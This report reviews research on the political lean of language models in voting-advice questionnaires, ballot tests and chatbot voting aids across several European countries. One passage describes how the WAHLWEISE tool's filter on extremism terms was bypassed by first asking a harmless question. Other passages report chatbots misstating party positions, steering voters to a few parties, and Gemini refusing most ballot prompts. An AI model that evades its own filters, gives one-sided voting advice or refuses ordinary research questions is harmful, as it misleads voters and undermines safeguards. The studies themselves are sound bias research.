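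Meyer (2026) reports in *Welche Partei passt zu Ihnen?* that all 15 parties on the ballot had answered the questionnaire. Its topics included a wealth tax, reversing the coal exit, a speed limit of 30 km/h in built-up areas and extending primary school to the sixth year. Some of these are state matters, so the test also shows whether the pattern from federal elections holds for other issues.

The pattern held for nearly all the models. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 86.8% with the Greens (66 of a possible 76 points) and 34.2% with the AfD (26 points). That put Claude as close to the Greens as the Left party was in the 2021 federal edition. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, scored above 80% with green and left-wing parties.

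Grok 4.5 reversed the order. It scored 82.4% with the FDP and 81.1% with the CDU, and the SPD and the Left came last. It was also the only model to agree with the AfD more than half of the time.

Grok 4.5 probably left one statement without a usable answer. Its 82.4% match with the FDP fits 61 points out of 74, and its 81.1% match with the CDU fits 60 out of 74. No whole number of points out of 76 gives 82.4%, and neither does an average over six complete runs. If one statement was left out, the FDP led the CDU by a single point, and changing one answer from "agree" to "neutral" could have reversed their order. Describing Grok 4.5 as close to both parties is therefore safer than calling it an FDP supporter.

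The FAZ compared only the larger parties, although the highest scores usually went to small ones such as Volt, which is strongly pro-European, and the Tierschutzpartei, which campaigns for animal protection. "Nearest to the Greens" therefore means nearest among the parties the newspaper included.

### The imaginary parliament

The FAZ also turned the answers into an imaginary state parliament. The Greens won 39.5% of the vote, followed by the SPD, the Left, the Free Voters (a centre-right party with roots in local politics) and the FDP. Ansage's *Würde die KI wirklich grün wählen?*, a critical commentary published on a partisan German blog, explains that only the party with the highest agreement score counted. The Greens received 37 of the 83 seats, while the CDU and the AfD received none.

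The percentages fit a rule in which each of the 114 runs (19 models, six times each) counts as one vote. The Greens' 39.5% would be 45 runs. One model's six runs would be worth 5.3%, just above the 5% that a party needs to enter a German state parliament. This would explain how Grok alone could get the FDP into parliament, as Népszava reports. The CDU scored only 1.3 points less than the FDP with Grok, but under this rule it would have received no votes from Grok's runs.

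The Free Voters' seats are harder to explain. They could enter this parliament only by coming first in several runs, but according to Népszava, every model except Grok agreed far more with the Greens, the SPD and the Left than with the other parties. Either the newspaper used a more complicated rule or the pattern had exceptions other than Grok.

In the real election, the AfD won 43.8% and the Greens 8.9%, according to provisional results in Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt 2026* (2026). The imaginary parliament looks very different, but counting only each model's top party exaggerates the difference, because a model that agrees 80% with the Greens and 79% with the SPD counts the same as one that agrees only with the Greens.

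Ansage tried the opposite method. It had GPT answer the questionnaire once and gave every party seats in proportion to its agreement score. The Greens and the SPD tied for first place, and the CDU and the AfD entered parliament. This method has the same fault as Hartmann and colleagues' vote shares, because even the party the model agrees with least gets a sizeable share. The agreement scores are the more useful part of the FAZ test.

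Ansage also relays that Gemini and Claude were reluctant to commit and cited neutrality. In this edition, a respondent who is neutral on every statement would come closest to the CDU, excluding the small parties. Hedging should therefore have moved the models towards the CDU, so it can't explain why nearly all of them ended up on the left.

### Grok before and after 2025

Grok sometimes leaned left too. When Kurtulus and Kruspe tested it in English, Grok 3 mini scored 0.66 with the Greens and 0.63 with the SPD, compared with 0.37 for the CDU/CSU and 0.11 for the AfD. It was closer to the Greens than ChatGPT was. It also gave the most non-answers, mainly on asylum seekers' work permits, the right to strike and the mention of God in the constitution.

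The 2025 and 2026 tests used different questionnaires, formulas and languages, and Grok 3 mini is a small model. These differences can move a score by many points, but in the other German tests they did not put the FDP and the CDU ahead of all the left parties. A change in Grok itself is a much more likely explanation, especially since xAI's leadership had announced that it wanted to make Grok less "woke".

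Grok also stands out in tests with other methods. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots American political quizzes and described Grok as the one noticeable exception. In June 2026, DIW Berlin, an economic research institute, had five chatbots judge how effectively different parties would govern. Only SuperGrok, the paid version, put the AfD first on about half of the indicators. This result doesn't contradict Grok 4.5's higher agreement with the FDP and the CDU, because the DIW test asked about competence rather than policy.

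In the Swedish writing test by Bruinsma and colleagues, the average positions of Grok and the other five models were all closest to the Social Democrats. In Dagens PS's *Forskare* (2026), however, the researchers said that Grok's texts differed sharply from the other models' on migration, crime and gender.

An experiment on the American midterm elections in November 2026 suggests that web search may partly explain the models' political lean. The company Convovo asked models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and required them to name one candidate. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%, according to UA.News' *Grok wybierał Republikanów w 92%, GPT Demokratów*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Grok often cited conservative sources, including a Christian voter guide in 39% of its answers, while GPT relied more on Wikipedia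 and news agencies. Spektrum's *US-Zwischenwahlen* likewise attributes the lean to the models' choice of sources and topics.

Tapan Parikh, a professor at Cornell University, repeated 30 of the races with web search switched off. GPT mostly kept its preference for Democrats, choosing the Democrat 24 times, the Republican once and nobody five times. Grok no longer preferred Republicans, declining to choose in 27 races and picking the Democrat in the other three.

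Thirty races are a small sample, and Convovo's requests to Grok also carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could not see or remove. Choosing between candidates also differs from answering policy statements. Still, anyone who repeats the Saxony-Anhalt test should run Grok both with and without search, because the scores might otherwise reflect the websites it finds rather than the model.

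### The placements side by side

The table brings together the main tests in which models answered a VAA's statements and the testers compared them with the parties' own answers.

| Test | Election | Models | Runs | Nearest party | Farthest party | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Broek (Leiden University) | Netherlands, 2021 | ChatGPT | not reported | Socialist Party, Denk, D66 | JA21, BBB, FVD | StemWijzer |
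| Hartmann and colleagues | German federal, 2021 | ChatGPT | 6, four of them reworded, reordered or translated | Greens, at times tied with the Left | AfD | Wahl-O-Mat |
| Batzner and colleagues | 11 German elections, 2021–2023 | 6 commercial | 10 | Greens for four models, SPD for two | AfD | Wahl-O-Mat |
| Rettenberger and colleagues | European, 2024, German parties | 5 open | one result per language | Greens for the largest model | AfD for the largest model | Wahl-O-Mat |
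| Exler and colleagues | German federal, 2025 | 7 open | one result per language | Left, Greens or SPD | one of AfD, CDU/CSU and FDP | Wahl-O-Mat |
| Dormuth and colleagues | German federal, 2025 | 3 | 5 | a different left party for each model | AfD | Wahl-O-Mat with double weights |
| Kurtulus and Kruspe | German federal, 2025 | 3 | 100 | Greens or SPD, one tie with the Left | AfD | identical answers only |
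| FAZ (Népszava) | Saxony-Anhalt, 2026 | 19 | 6 | Greens most often, FDP for Grok 4.5 | SPD and Left for Grok 4.5; AfD no higher than 50% for the others | Wahl-O-Mat |

The split between left and right is far more consistent than the order within the left. The Greens come first most often, but the SPD and the Left each lead for some models, sometimes within the same study and usually by only a few points. The distance from the AfD is much larger and appears under every formula, with Grok 4.5 as the clear exception.

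The models also resemble each other, whether their developers are American, European or Chinese. Direct comparisons of their answers are better evidence of this than similar party scores, because two models that each match the Greens on 80% of statements could still differ from each other on up to 40%. The Stuttgart test compared the answers directly and found them very similar. In the 100-run study, the three models also largely agreed with each other, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova. On that study's map, the models sit next to the centre-left parties but form a separate group, probably because they chose "neutral" more often.

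### How much of the evidence is German

Seven of the eight tests in the table use Wahl-O-Mat. They cover 14 editions, but Batzner and colleagues alone used 11 of those, and three studies share the 2025 federal edition. Wahl-O-Mat also uses the same method to choose statements for each edition and includes largely the same parties. The 2021 edition favoured the SPD and the Greens when a respondent agreed with every statement. If later editions do the same, repeating the test in Germany will not remove that effect.

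Most tests based on other countries' questionnaires measure something slightly different. Ceron and colleagues used statements from seven European countries and found a reliable left lean only in larger models. Barmettler used Switzerland's Smartvote and placed most models slightly left of centre on the political map. The Swedish researchers scored written texts instead of answers.

In Denmark, Stephanie Brandl and two political scientists tested several leading chatbots in February and March 2026. They concluded that the chatbots were biased and that people should not rely on them for political advice, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

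For the 2024 European election, *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024) had chatbots rate parties by name. A high rating may reflect a party's reputation as much as its policies, so the ratings do not measure agreement. In Sweden, the average recommendation scores were 7.4 for the Greens, 7.3 for the Social Democrats, 6.4 for the conservative Moderates and 6.0 for the Left Party. The Moderates ranked above the Left Party, so the ratings do not simply fall from left to right. By far the largest gap was between the radical-right Sweden Democrats, at 2.9, and the established parties, including those on the centre-right.

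## Does the placement predict what a model does elsewhere?

People are more likely to ask a chatbot which party suits them, what a party wants or whether a proposal is a good idea than to ask it to fill in Wahl-O-Mat. The evidence is mixed on whether a model whose questionnaire answers place it near the Greens also favours green and left-wing positions in these tasks. In two of the largest tests, the models behaved quite differently from what their placement would suggest.

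### From Smartvote to the ballot paper

Swiss citizens vote on national policy up to four times a year. Before each vote, they receive an official booklet about the proposals, and the parties publish yes-or-no recommendations. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Joel Barmettler used this material to test whether models' Smartvote answers predict their choices on real proposals. The test covered 48 national proposals from March 2021 to March 2026, including a ban on face coverings, a climate law and an electronic identity card.

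The Smartvote part of the study tested 66 models on 67 questions. For the ballots, Barmettler chose nine leading models from nine developers, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Each model received every proposal in German, French, Italian and Romansh and had to answer yes or no. The prompt contained the booklet's summary, the summary with factual background, or the full text with arguments from both sides. The main results use the German summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of these prompts, which left eight models.

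To compare the two tests, Barmettler ranked the six main parties from left to right and calculated the rank correlation between that order and each model's agreement with the parties. A negative correlation means that agreement falls towards the right. The average for the eight models was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the ballots, although none of the eight individual correlations on the ballots was significant. The correlation was higher on the ballots than on Smartvote for all eight models (p = 0.008, the lowest value the significance test can give with eight models).

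Five of the eight models agreed most with The Centre, and Claude agreed most with the Green Liberals, so the positive average does not mean that the models sided with the far right. On average, the models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with The Centre on Smartvote, but 22 points less on the ballots.

A model's position on Smartvote also did not predict whether it would vote further left than other models (ρ = −0.25, p = 0.55). This is weak evidence that no link exists, because with eight models a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 in either direction to be significant. The models' Smartvote positions were also very similar, which would make any link harder to detect.

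### Possible reasons for the shift to the centre

Barmettler's preferred explanation is that Smartvote's questions are about principles, while a ballot proposal is a specific bill with costs. A model may support a progressive idea on Smartvote and still reject a bill that would carry it out. Left-wing parties recommend change more often than other parties, so a model that rejects more bills will agree with them less often.

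The study's design fits this explanation poorly. The German summaries contained no arguments for or against, while the Smartvote prompts did. Adding the arguments to the ballot texts also made little difference, since the models gave the same answer at all three levels of detail on 81% to 96% of the proposals.

A habit of rejecting bills is clearly visible in only two of the models.

| Model | Yes votes, German summaries | Same answer in all four languages |
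|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 50.0% |

Grok voted yes on three of the 48 proposals and Mistral on eight. Barmettler classified "yes" as the progressive answer on 23 proposals and the conservative answer on 17. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, and Mistral rejected 78% and 88%. This tendency to vote no affects the scores in the same way as yes-saying. The two models' agreement with a party mostly depends on how often that party recommended a no. The other six models voted yes about half the time or more, so a tendency to vote no can't explain why they moved too.

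Some models may have memorized the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of Swiss voters on 47 of the 48 proposals, including 12 of the 13 closest votes, in which the winning side got 55% or less. A model that judged each proposal on its merits would be unlikely to pick the winner of nearly every close vote.

Barmettler tested whether the models were recalling vote results by comparing votes held before and after each model's release. Command A matched the popular result on 80% of the earlier votes and 75% of the later ones, and Llama on 75% and 62.5%. Neither drop is significant. But each of the later figures is based on only eight proposals, and GPT-5.4 is so recent that nearly all the votes came before its release.

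Remembering the vote results could have moved the models towards The Centre if some parties win more often than others. Barmettler rules this out because knowing a result does not determine which party a model agrees with. But The Centre usually supports the compromises that parliament has passed, and Swiss voters usually accept them, so a model that simply repeated the results would agree with The Centre more than with the Social Democrats. Scoring the real results against the party recommendations, as if they were another model's answers, would show how large this effect is.

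The two tests also use different scales. Smartvote has four answers, and under Barmettler's squared formula a model that answers "rather yes" where a party answers "yes" loses only about 6% of the available score on that question. On a ballot, the model's vote either matches the party's position or doesn't. Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 points from Smartvote to the ballots and agreement with the FDP fell by 6, but part of each drop comes from the change of scale, so the order of the parties is safer to compare than the percentages.

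However, the models moved only from the centre-left to the centre, which is not a reversal. Barmettler's own map had already placed the average model nearest to the Green Liberals and The Centre on Smartvote, and for 37 of the 66 models, agreement did not fall steadily from left to right. Most of those 37 agreed most with the Green Liberals. The shift was still large enough to make the Smartvote ranking a poor predictor of whose voting recommendations the models would match.

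### The same ballot in four languages

GPT-5.4's votes barely changed with the language of the proposals, but Mistral's changed a lot. Mistral voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German, 19% in French, 38% in Italian and 82% in Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers. It refused 42% of the proposals in Romansh, so the 82% is based on only about 28 answers. Llama voted yes on 94% of the proposals in Italian and on 54% to 65% in the other languages.

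French- and German-speaking Swiss often vote differently, for example on relations with the EU and on welfare. The models' answers in the two languages did not follow this divide. The correlation between the voters' gaps and the models' gaps was −0.23 and not significant, though a test with 48 proposals would miss a moderate correlation almost half the time. If a model approves nearly everything in Italian, it is more likely to tend to say yes in that language than to have a separate set of Italian-Swiss opinions.

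Refusals varied just as much. Gemini refused 98% of the German summaries but 13% of the proposals when it received the full text. Grok refused more when it got more text. It refused 50% to 73% of the longer French versions and 22% to 27% of the longer German ones, compared with under 9% elsewhere. A placement based on one language and one prompt length does not show this variation.

### Gemini as a voting adviser

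In a ballot test the model still gives its own answer. When a voter describes their views and asks for a suitable party, those views, not the model's own lean, should decide the answer. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested whether they do, using the views of 6,022 people surveyed after voting in Germany's 2025 federal election.

Survey respondents placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 11 on three issues: taxes and social services, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth. They also rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini 3 Flash these answers for 20 people at a time, without their age, class or education, and asked it to name the party each person should vote for.

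They then compared the advice with a simple proximity model, which works much like a voting advice tool. It takes each party's position from the Chapel Hill ratings and calculates

congruence = −Σ(importance × |voter's position − party's position|).

The best match is the party whose score is closest to zero. If a voter is at 8 on immigration and rates its importance 5, a party at 9 loses 5 points and a party at 11 loses 15.

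Gemini and the proximity model chose the same party for about 68% of the respondents. Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of respondents and the proximity model to 19%, while just under 15% said they had voted for it. Gemini recommended the Left to under 2%, compared with 5% for the proximity model, and it hardly ever chose the BSW. If a left-wing lean had influenced the advice, Gemini should have recommended the AfD too rarely and the left-wing parties too often.

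Most errors stayed within a political camp. Nearly all the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the proximity model had matched with the CDU/CSU or the FDP, and most of the Left's matches went to the SPD. The main exception was a sizeable group that moved from the SPD to the CDU/CSU. When Atkinson and Saproza repeated the whole test, 85% of the respondents got the same party again and the parties' overall shares were practically identical, so the pattern was not due to chance.

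Atkinson and Saproza suggest, as one explanation, that the AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training text than the Left or the BSW. This could explain the small parties' low numbers, but not why the AfD gained so much from the CDU/CSU, which is well known and has led most German governments.

They also suggest that Gemini may have looked for a party clearly on the voter's side of an issue instead of the nearest one. Political scientists call this the directional model of voting. If a voter is at 8 on immigration and the midpoint is 6, a moderate party at 8.5 is nearer to the voter than a radical one at 11. But the directional model multiplies the voter's distance from the midpoint by the party's, which gives 2 × 2.5 = 5 for the moderate party and 2 × 5 = 10 for the radical one. This would help the AfD. On taxes and services, however, it should have helped the Left against the more moderate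 SPD, and the opposite happened.

A mismatch between the data and the prompt could also be the cause. In the paper's description of the survey, 1 on the tax scale means lower taxes, while in the prompt it means higher taxes and more services. The researchers reversed the item to match the expert ratings, but the footnote reporting this doesn't specify whether they did so before giving Gemini the data. If they did it afterwards, Gemini would have treated supporters of the welfare state as supporters of tax cuts, making it less likely to assign people to the Left or the BSW. The prompt's wording suggests that they reversed it beforehand, and the uploaded files would show whether they did.

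Following the advice would still have moved just over half of the respondents to a party closer to their views on the three issues than the one they had voted for, and about 12% to a party further away. The gain was 43% larger for people with the lowest political interest, whom ordinary voting advice tools seldom reach, than for those with the highest. But three issues leave out most of what people vote on, such as rents, pensions or trust in a candidate, and real users would not describe their views as numbers.

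Atkinson and Saproza tested a case in which the user supplies the political views. When a user only asks whom to vote for, the model has less information to work with, and its own lean may matter more. GPT-6.1 Sol's strong preference for Democrats in the test of the American midterms would fit this. OpenAI announced before the 2024 presidential election that ChatGPT would not recommend candidates even when users asked. Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried usually gave a recommendation when pressed.

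### Two parties for most Dutch voters

A week before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a comparison of four chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the green and social democratic GroenLinks–PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in over 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the PVV's share as 30% and GroenLinks–PvdA's as 25%.

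If the test voters had been spread evenly over a dozen parties, any two parties together should have come first in about 17% of cases. According to the University of Amsterdam's summary (2025), the chatbots hardly ever recommended the Christian democratic CDA, the agrarian BBB, the Calvinist SGP or Denk, even to voters whose positions matched these parties perfectly. The social-liberal D66, which won the election a week later, barely appeared either.

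StemWijzer and Kieskompas are imperfect standards, since a different formula can change a voter's top party. But no reasonable formula would rank a party below others when the voter agrees with it on everything, so the chatbots were making real errors, similar to Gemini's in Germany. The chatbots steered right-wing voters to the PVV and left-wing voters to GroenLinks–PvdA, so they mostly identified the correct side of the political spectrum and then picked its best-known party.

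The centre almost disappeared in the Dutch advice, which leaned neither left nor right. In the Swiss ballots, the centre gained. Neither result follows from the finding that chatbots' own answers are closest to green and left parties.

The authority repeated the exercise before the municipal elections of March 2026. This time the chatbots systematically overlooked local parties, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator warns AI chatbots ignore local parties ahead of municipal elections*. A model's training text contains little about a party that stands in a single town. StemWijzer avoids the problem by asking the parties directly.

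Some Dutch websites offered voting aids built on language models for the same elections, including keus.nl, which ran on Claude. In a written answer to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the government described such tools as unreliable even under very strict instructions, because they predict likely text instead of drawing on election information that experts have checked. The document cites a report by the regional broadcaster RTV Utrecht about a voting aid that recommended parties that were not standing.

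In the Danish test by the University of Copenhagen, chatbots likewise favoured certain parties when researchers asked them whom users should vote for. Euronews (2025) reports a proposal that chatbots should decline to give voting advice, as they decline to help build weapons. That would stop the bad recommendations, but chatbots could still describe a party's policies wrongly when asked about them.

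### Knowing a party's position and sharing it

"Do you agree that flights should be taxed higher?" tests which position a model gives as its own, while "Do the Greens agree that flights should be taxed higher?" tests whether it can report a party's position correctly. A model's answers could match the Greens' on nearly every statement even if it couldn't report any of their positions. It could also report the AfD's whole programme accurately while giving answers that contradict all of it.

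Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) measured the knowledge separately in *MÖVE*, a set of tests that helps German public authorities choose a language model. In one test, models must state how a given party answered each Wahl-O-Mat statement from the federal elections of 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025. The test covers 4,788 answers from 64 parties. Dalerci and colleagues did not ask the models for their own positions, to keep the prompt from pushing them into a political role.

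DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o mini did best of the 39 models, with 67.1% of the answers correct. GPT-4o got 62.4%. Larger models generally did better. The median for small European models was 31.2%, slightly below the 33.3% expected from random guessing among three answers.

Random guessing is a weak baseline because parties agree with statements more often than they disagree. For the six main parties in the 2021 Wahl-O-Mat, always guessing "agree" would have been right on 116 of 228 answers, or 51%. The best models in MÖVE therefore knew a fair amount, but far less than 67% suggests. Many of the 64 parties are tiny, though, and the test left out the strongest models of late 2026.

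Errors on this scale would make a chatbot a poor substitute for Wahl-O-Mat. Suppose that a voter shares 90% of party A's positions and 60% of party B's, that all answers are either "agree" or "disagree", and that the chatbot gets each party position right 67% of the time. The match it calculates with party A will on average be

0.67 × 0.90 + 0.33 × 0.10 = 0.64,

and the match with party B will be 0.67 × 0.60 + 0.33 × 0.40 = 0.53. A gap of 30 points shrinks to about 10. With 38 statements, chance alone would then put party B first in a noticeable share of cases, even if the chatbot had no political lean at all.

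Developers of voting aids try to solve this by giving the model the manifestos. The software searches them for passages relevant to the user's question and adds these to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Before the 2025 election, Dormuth and colleagues tested two such German tools, Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE, whose developers promised neutral information. Wahl.Chat used a GPT-4 model and could also search the web, while WAHLWEISE used Meta's Llama.

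The researchers asked each tool about the positions of five parties on the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements. They used two wordings, one that offered "neutral" as an option and one that asked only whether the party agreed. Wahl.Chat's answers differed from the parties' own in 25% of cases. Most of these errors involved a neutral answer, but in 5.5% of cases, or about 21 of 380, Wahl.Chat gave the opposite of the party's position. For example, the FDP wanted to keep allowing new heating systems that run entirely on gas or oil, but Wahl.Chat inferred from the party's enthusiasm for modern technology that the party probably opposed them.

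WAHLWEISE's answers differed from the parties' in 54% of cases. It reported that the SPD, the chancellor's party at the time, did not support further military aid to Ukraine, although the party's manifesto explicitly did. Its answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. For 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement, it described the party as neutral or in favour under the first wording and as opposed under the second. It never changed in the other direction.

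Some of the disagreement may come from using the parties' own answers as the standard. A party can tick "agree" on a subject that its manifesto never mentions, in which case a tool that relies on the manifesto correctly reports no clear position. This doesn't explain the opposite answers or the mistake about Ukraine. Wahl.Chat's errors also don't follow the usual political lean of language models. It was wrong most often about the Greens (32%) and least often about the AfD (21%).

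WAHLWEISE was also easy to manipulate, in ways that could not have been predicted from an agreement score. When Dormuth and colleagues asked it directly about 54 sensitive terms, mostly connected with extremism, it blocked 43. When they asked a harmless question about education first, the filter let all 43 through. The tool then named the FDP as the party closest to a banned far-right group, saying both were liberal and cosmopolitan.

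Retrieval can work better than that. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) tested a purpose-built "VAA Bot" that uses the same general method. Users learned more about the parties' positions, and their opinions of the parties did not change. A tool can therefore inform voters without moving them towards the parties its underlying model tends to agree with. The German results suggest that this depends heavily on how well developers build and check the tool.

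### The developers' tests of even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic published their own tests of political bias in October and November 2025. Both companies test how a model treats users and arguments from different sides, but neither compares its models with parties.

OpenAI's test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model grades each reply for five faults: expressing political opinions as the tested model's own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and refusing without good reason. Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests, such as one for an essay supporting a Democratic policy and one for an essay supporting the Republican alternative. A grader checks whether the two replies are equally thorough and helpful.

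A model can do well on these tests and still have a clear party placement. If it writes equally good essays for and against a wealth tax, Anthropic's test counts it as even-handed, even if it answers "agree" to the same tax whenever a researcher forces it to choose. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should avoid giving a personal opinion, and Wahl-O-Mat can't score replies that don't give one. A model could also be placed in the middle of every party map and still write weak essays for conservative positions.

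In Anthropic's published results, Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%. In the Saxony-Anhalt test the following year, later models from the same two developers were at opposite ends, with Grok 4.5 closest to the FDP and Claude Sonnet 5 closest to the Greens. The versions differ, so this is not a direct comparison, but the two methods would allow one model to get both a high even-handedness score and a placement close to one party.

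The developers' tests are closer than a questionnaire to what someone who wants help with a speech would ask of a model. But the tests are mostly American, and "both sides" is a simpler idea in a country with two large parties than in the Netherlands or Germany. A model that treats Democrats and Republicans equally could still ignore the Dutch CDA. Language models also grade the tests, and they may miss one-sided assumptions that they share with the tested models.

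## Why the same lean keeps appearing

Nearly all the chatbots in the German tests were closer to the Greens, the SPD and the Left than to the AfD, although rival companies in America, Europe and China built them. If the lean has a political cause, these companies probably share it, and xAI probably changed or counteracted it before Grok 4.5.

### Training text

All these companies train on text from the web. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training text of three open models, Olmo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B, whose training collections do not overlap. Two language models classified each English document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the table, "pre-training" means the first stage of training.

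| Collection | Used for | Left | Right | Left documents per right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma3 | Olmo, pre-training | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino3 | Olmo, late pre-training | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pre-training | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.6 |
| SFT mix | Olmo, tuning on example answers | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 |
| DPO mix | Olmo, tuning on preferred answers | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 |

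Over 90% of the documents in every collection are neutral. In a test on news articles rated by people, the classifier found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so the imbalance toward the left may be larger than measured. A separate count, based on the known leanings of news outlets, also found an imbalance toward the left.

The researchers then measured whether the documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter migration rules. The results had an average correlation of 0.88 with the models' answers to the 239 VAA statements from seven European countries. Law and order had the weakest stance in both the documents and the models' answers.

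This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The left usually supports four of the eight policies and opposes most of the others, so any two left-leaning sources will correlate strongly, whether or not one learned from the other. The four pre-training collections also correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so each model would probably match another model's training text nearly as well as its own. Showing a causal effect would require training the same model on text with a different political balance. The documents are also in English and often about American subjects, such as gun laws and farming in California, so they are indirect evidence about a model's agreement with the German Greens.

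*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* tested models from China and elsewhere on the German Smartvote questions and found that country of origin made no significant difference to their positions (p = 0.872). Leading models from 19 families agreed with each other 92.3% on average, compared with 88.6% for Swiss politicians in the same party. Shared training text would explain this, because Chinese developers have little reason to care about a Swiss minimum wage but have access to the same German-language web as everyone else. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) also attributes the uniform lean to shared, largely Western text, but does not test this explanation.

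But the models would also resemble each other if developers tuned them in similar ways or trained them on each other's output, or if the questionnaire pushed every model in the same direction. The similarity makes national loyalty an unlikely cause of these placements, but it doesn't show that training text is the cause.

### Before and after instruction tuning

If the lean came only from web text, a base model, which has not yet been tuned to act as an assistant, should already have it in full. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, compared base and tuned models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families, along with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used 89 statements from the Political Compass and an international values survey, each in 30 versions, and scored the answers with

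bias = ((agree_R − disagree_R) − (agree_L − disagree_L)) / 2.

Here agree_R is the share of right-wing statements the model agreed with, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The score ranges from −1 (left) to +1 (right). For example, if a model agrees with 60% of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, and agrees with 30% of the right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its score is (−0.2 − 0.4) / 2 = −0.3.

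The base models scored around zero, and the tuned models were further left in all three families. The most left-leaning models were only in the middle of the left-wing quadrant, and GPT-4 was fairly close to the centre.

A model that agrees with everything scores zero on this measure, so the measure guards well against yes-saying. But a model that answers at random also scores zero, and base models are bad at answering questions. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored moderately left when the prompt asked for its opinion and far to the right when the prompt began "Please respond". *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) raises the possibility that tuning adds no lean and only makes an existing one measurable. For example, a base model with a true lean of −0.5 that answered at random four times out of five would score −0.1.

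Aldahoul and colleagues provide clearer before-and-after figures. They put American survey questions to the base and tuned versions of three models and placed the answers on a scale where the average strong Democrat is at −3.1 and the average strong Republican is at about +4.2. On the 2022 questions, tuning moved Qwen 2.5 7B left by 3.4 points, Falcon 3 by 2.9 and Llama 3.1 70B by 1.0. On the 2024 questions, the shifts were 3.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points. Qwen's shift on the 2022 questions was nearly half the distance between the average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican. Llama moved least because its base version already leaned left, at −1.7 on the 2022 questions.

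More than 85% of these base models' answers stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the options, so the models were not answering at random. But a model that supports nearly every proposal would pass this check and also land near the middle, because the survey contains both liberal and conservative proposals.

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the lean does not come mainly from pre-training. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between text and answers is already there by the end of pre-training, because the correlation rises only from 0.91 for the Olmo base model to 0.96 after the first stage of tuning. But the correlation would stay the same if tuning tripled the strength of every stance, so both findings fit a base model with a weak or inconsistent lean that tuning strengthens. The table of training collections also fits this, since Olmo's tuning examples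 contain less political content than its web text, but a much larger share of that content leans left.

The lean can arise without anyone intending it. The people who write or rank example answers may follow the norms of their own surroundings, or guess what their employer wants. Kamal and colleagues found that further training on neutral texts can also move a model's Compass scores, so some of the shift may not be political.

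### Reward models and truth

Reward models score a chatbot's answers during tuning. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether reward models favour a political side. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-wing and a right-wing view on the same topic. Three existing reward models trained on human preferences all gave the left-wing statements higher scores on average.

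This could simply reflect the preferences of the people who ranked the answers. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets, including science questions and facts from Wikipedia, and removed the few political examples they found. They trained three sizes of Pythia on each dataset, and 11 of the 12 resulting models favoured the left-wing statements. The lean was usually stronger in the larger models.

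Fulay and colleagues also checked whether false statements and right-wing ones merely share a style, such as more frequent use of "not". A simple model based only on short word sequences reproduced the lean for one dataset, a set of facts written by language models, but not for the other three. They did not identify the cause of the lean.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) suggests that truthful models accept the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change, which the political right more often rejects. The results by topic don't fit this explanation well. The reward models trained on truth preferred left-wing statements most strongly on labour unions, although scientific facts, such as those about chemistry, don't imply that unions should be stronger. On climate change, the preference was not significantly stronger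 than on the baseline topic. On taxes and the death penalty, these models preferred the right-wing statements.

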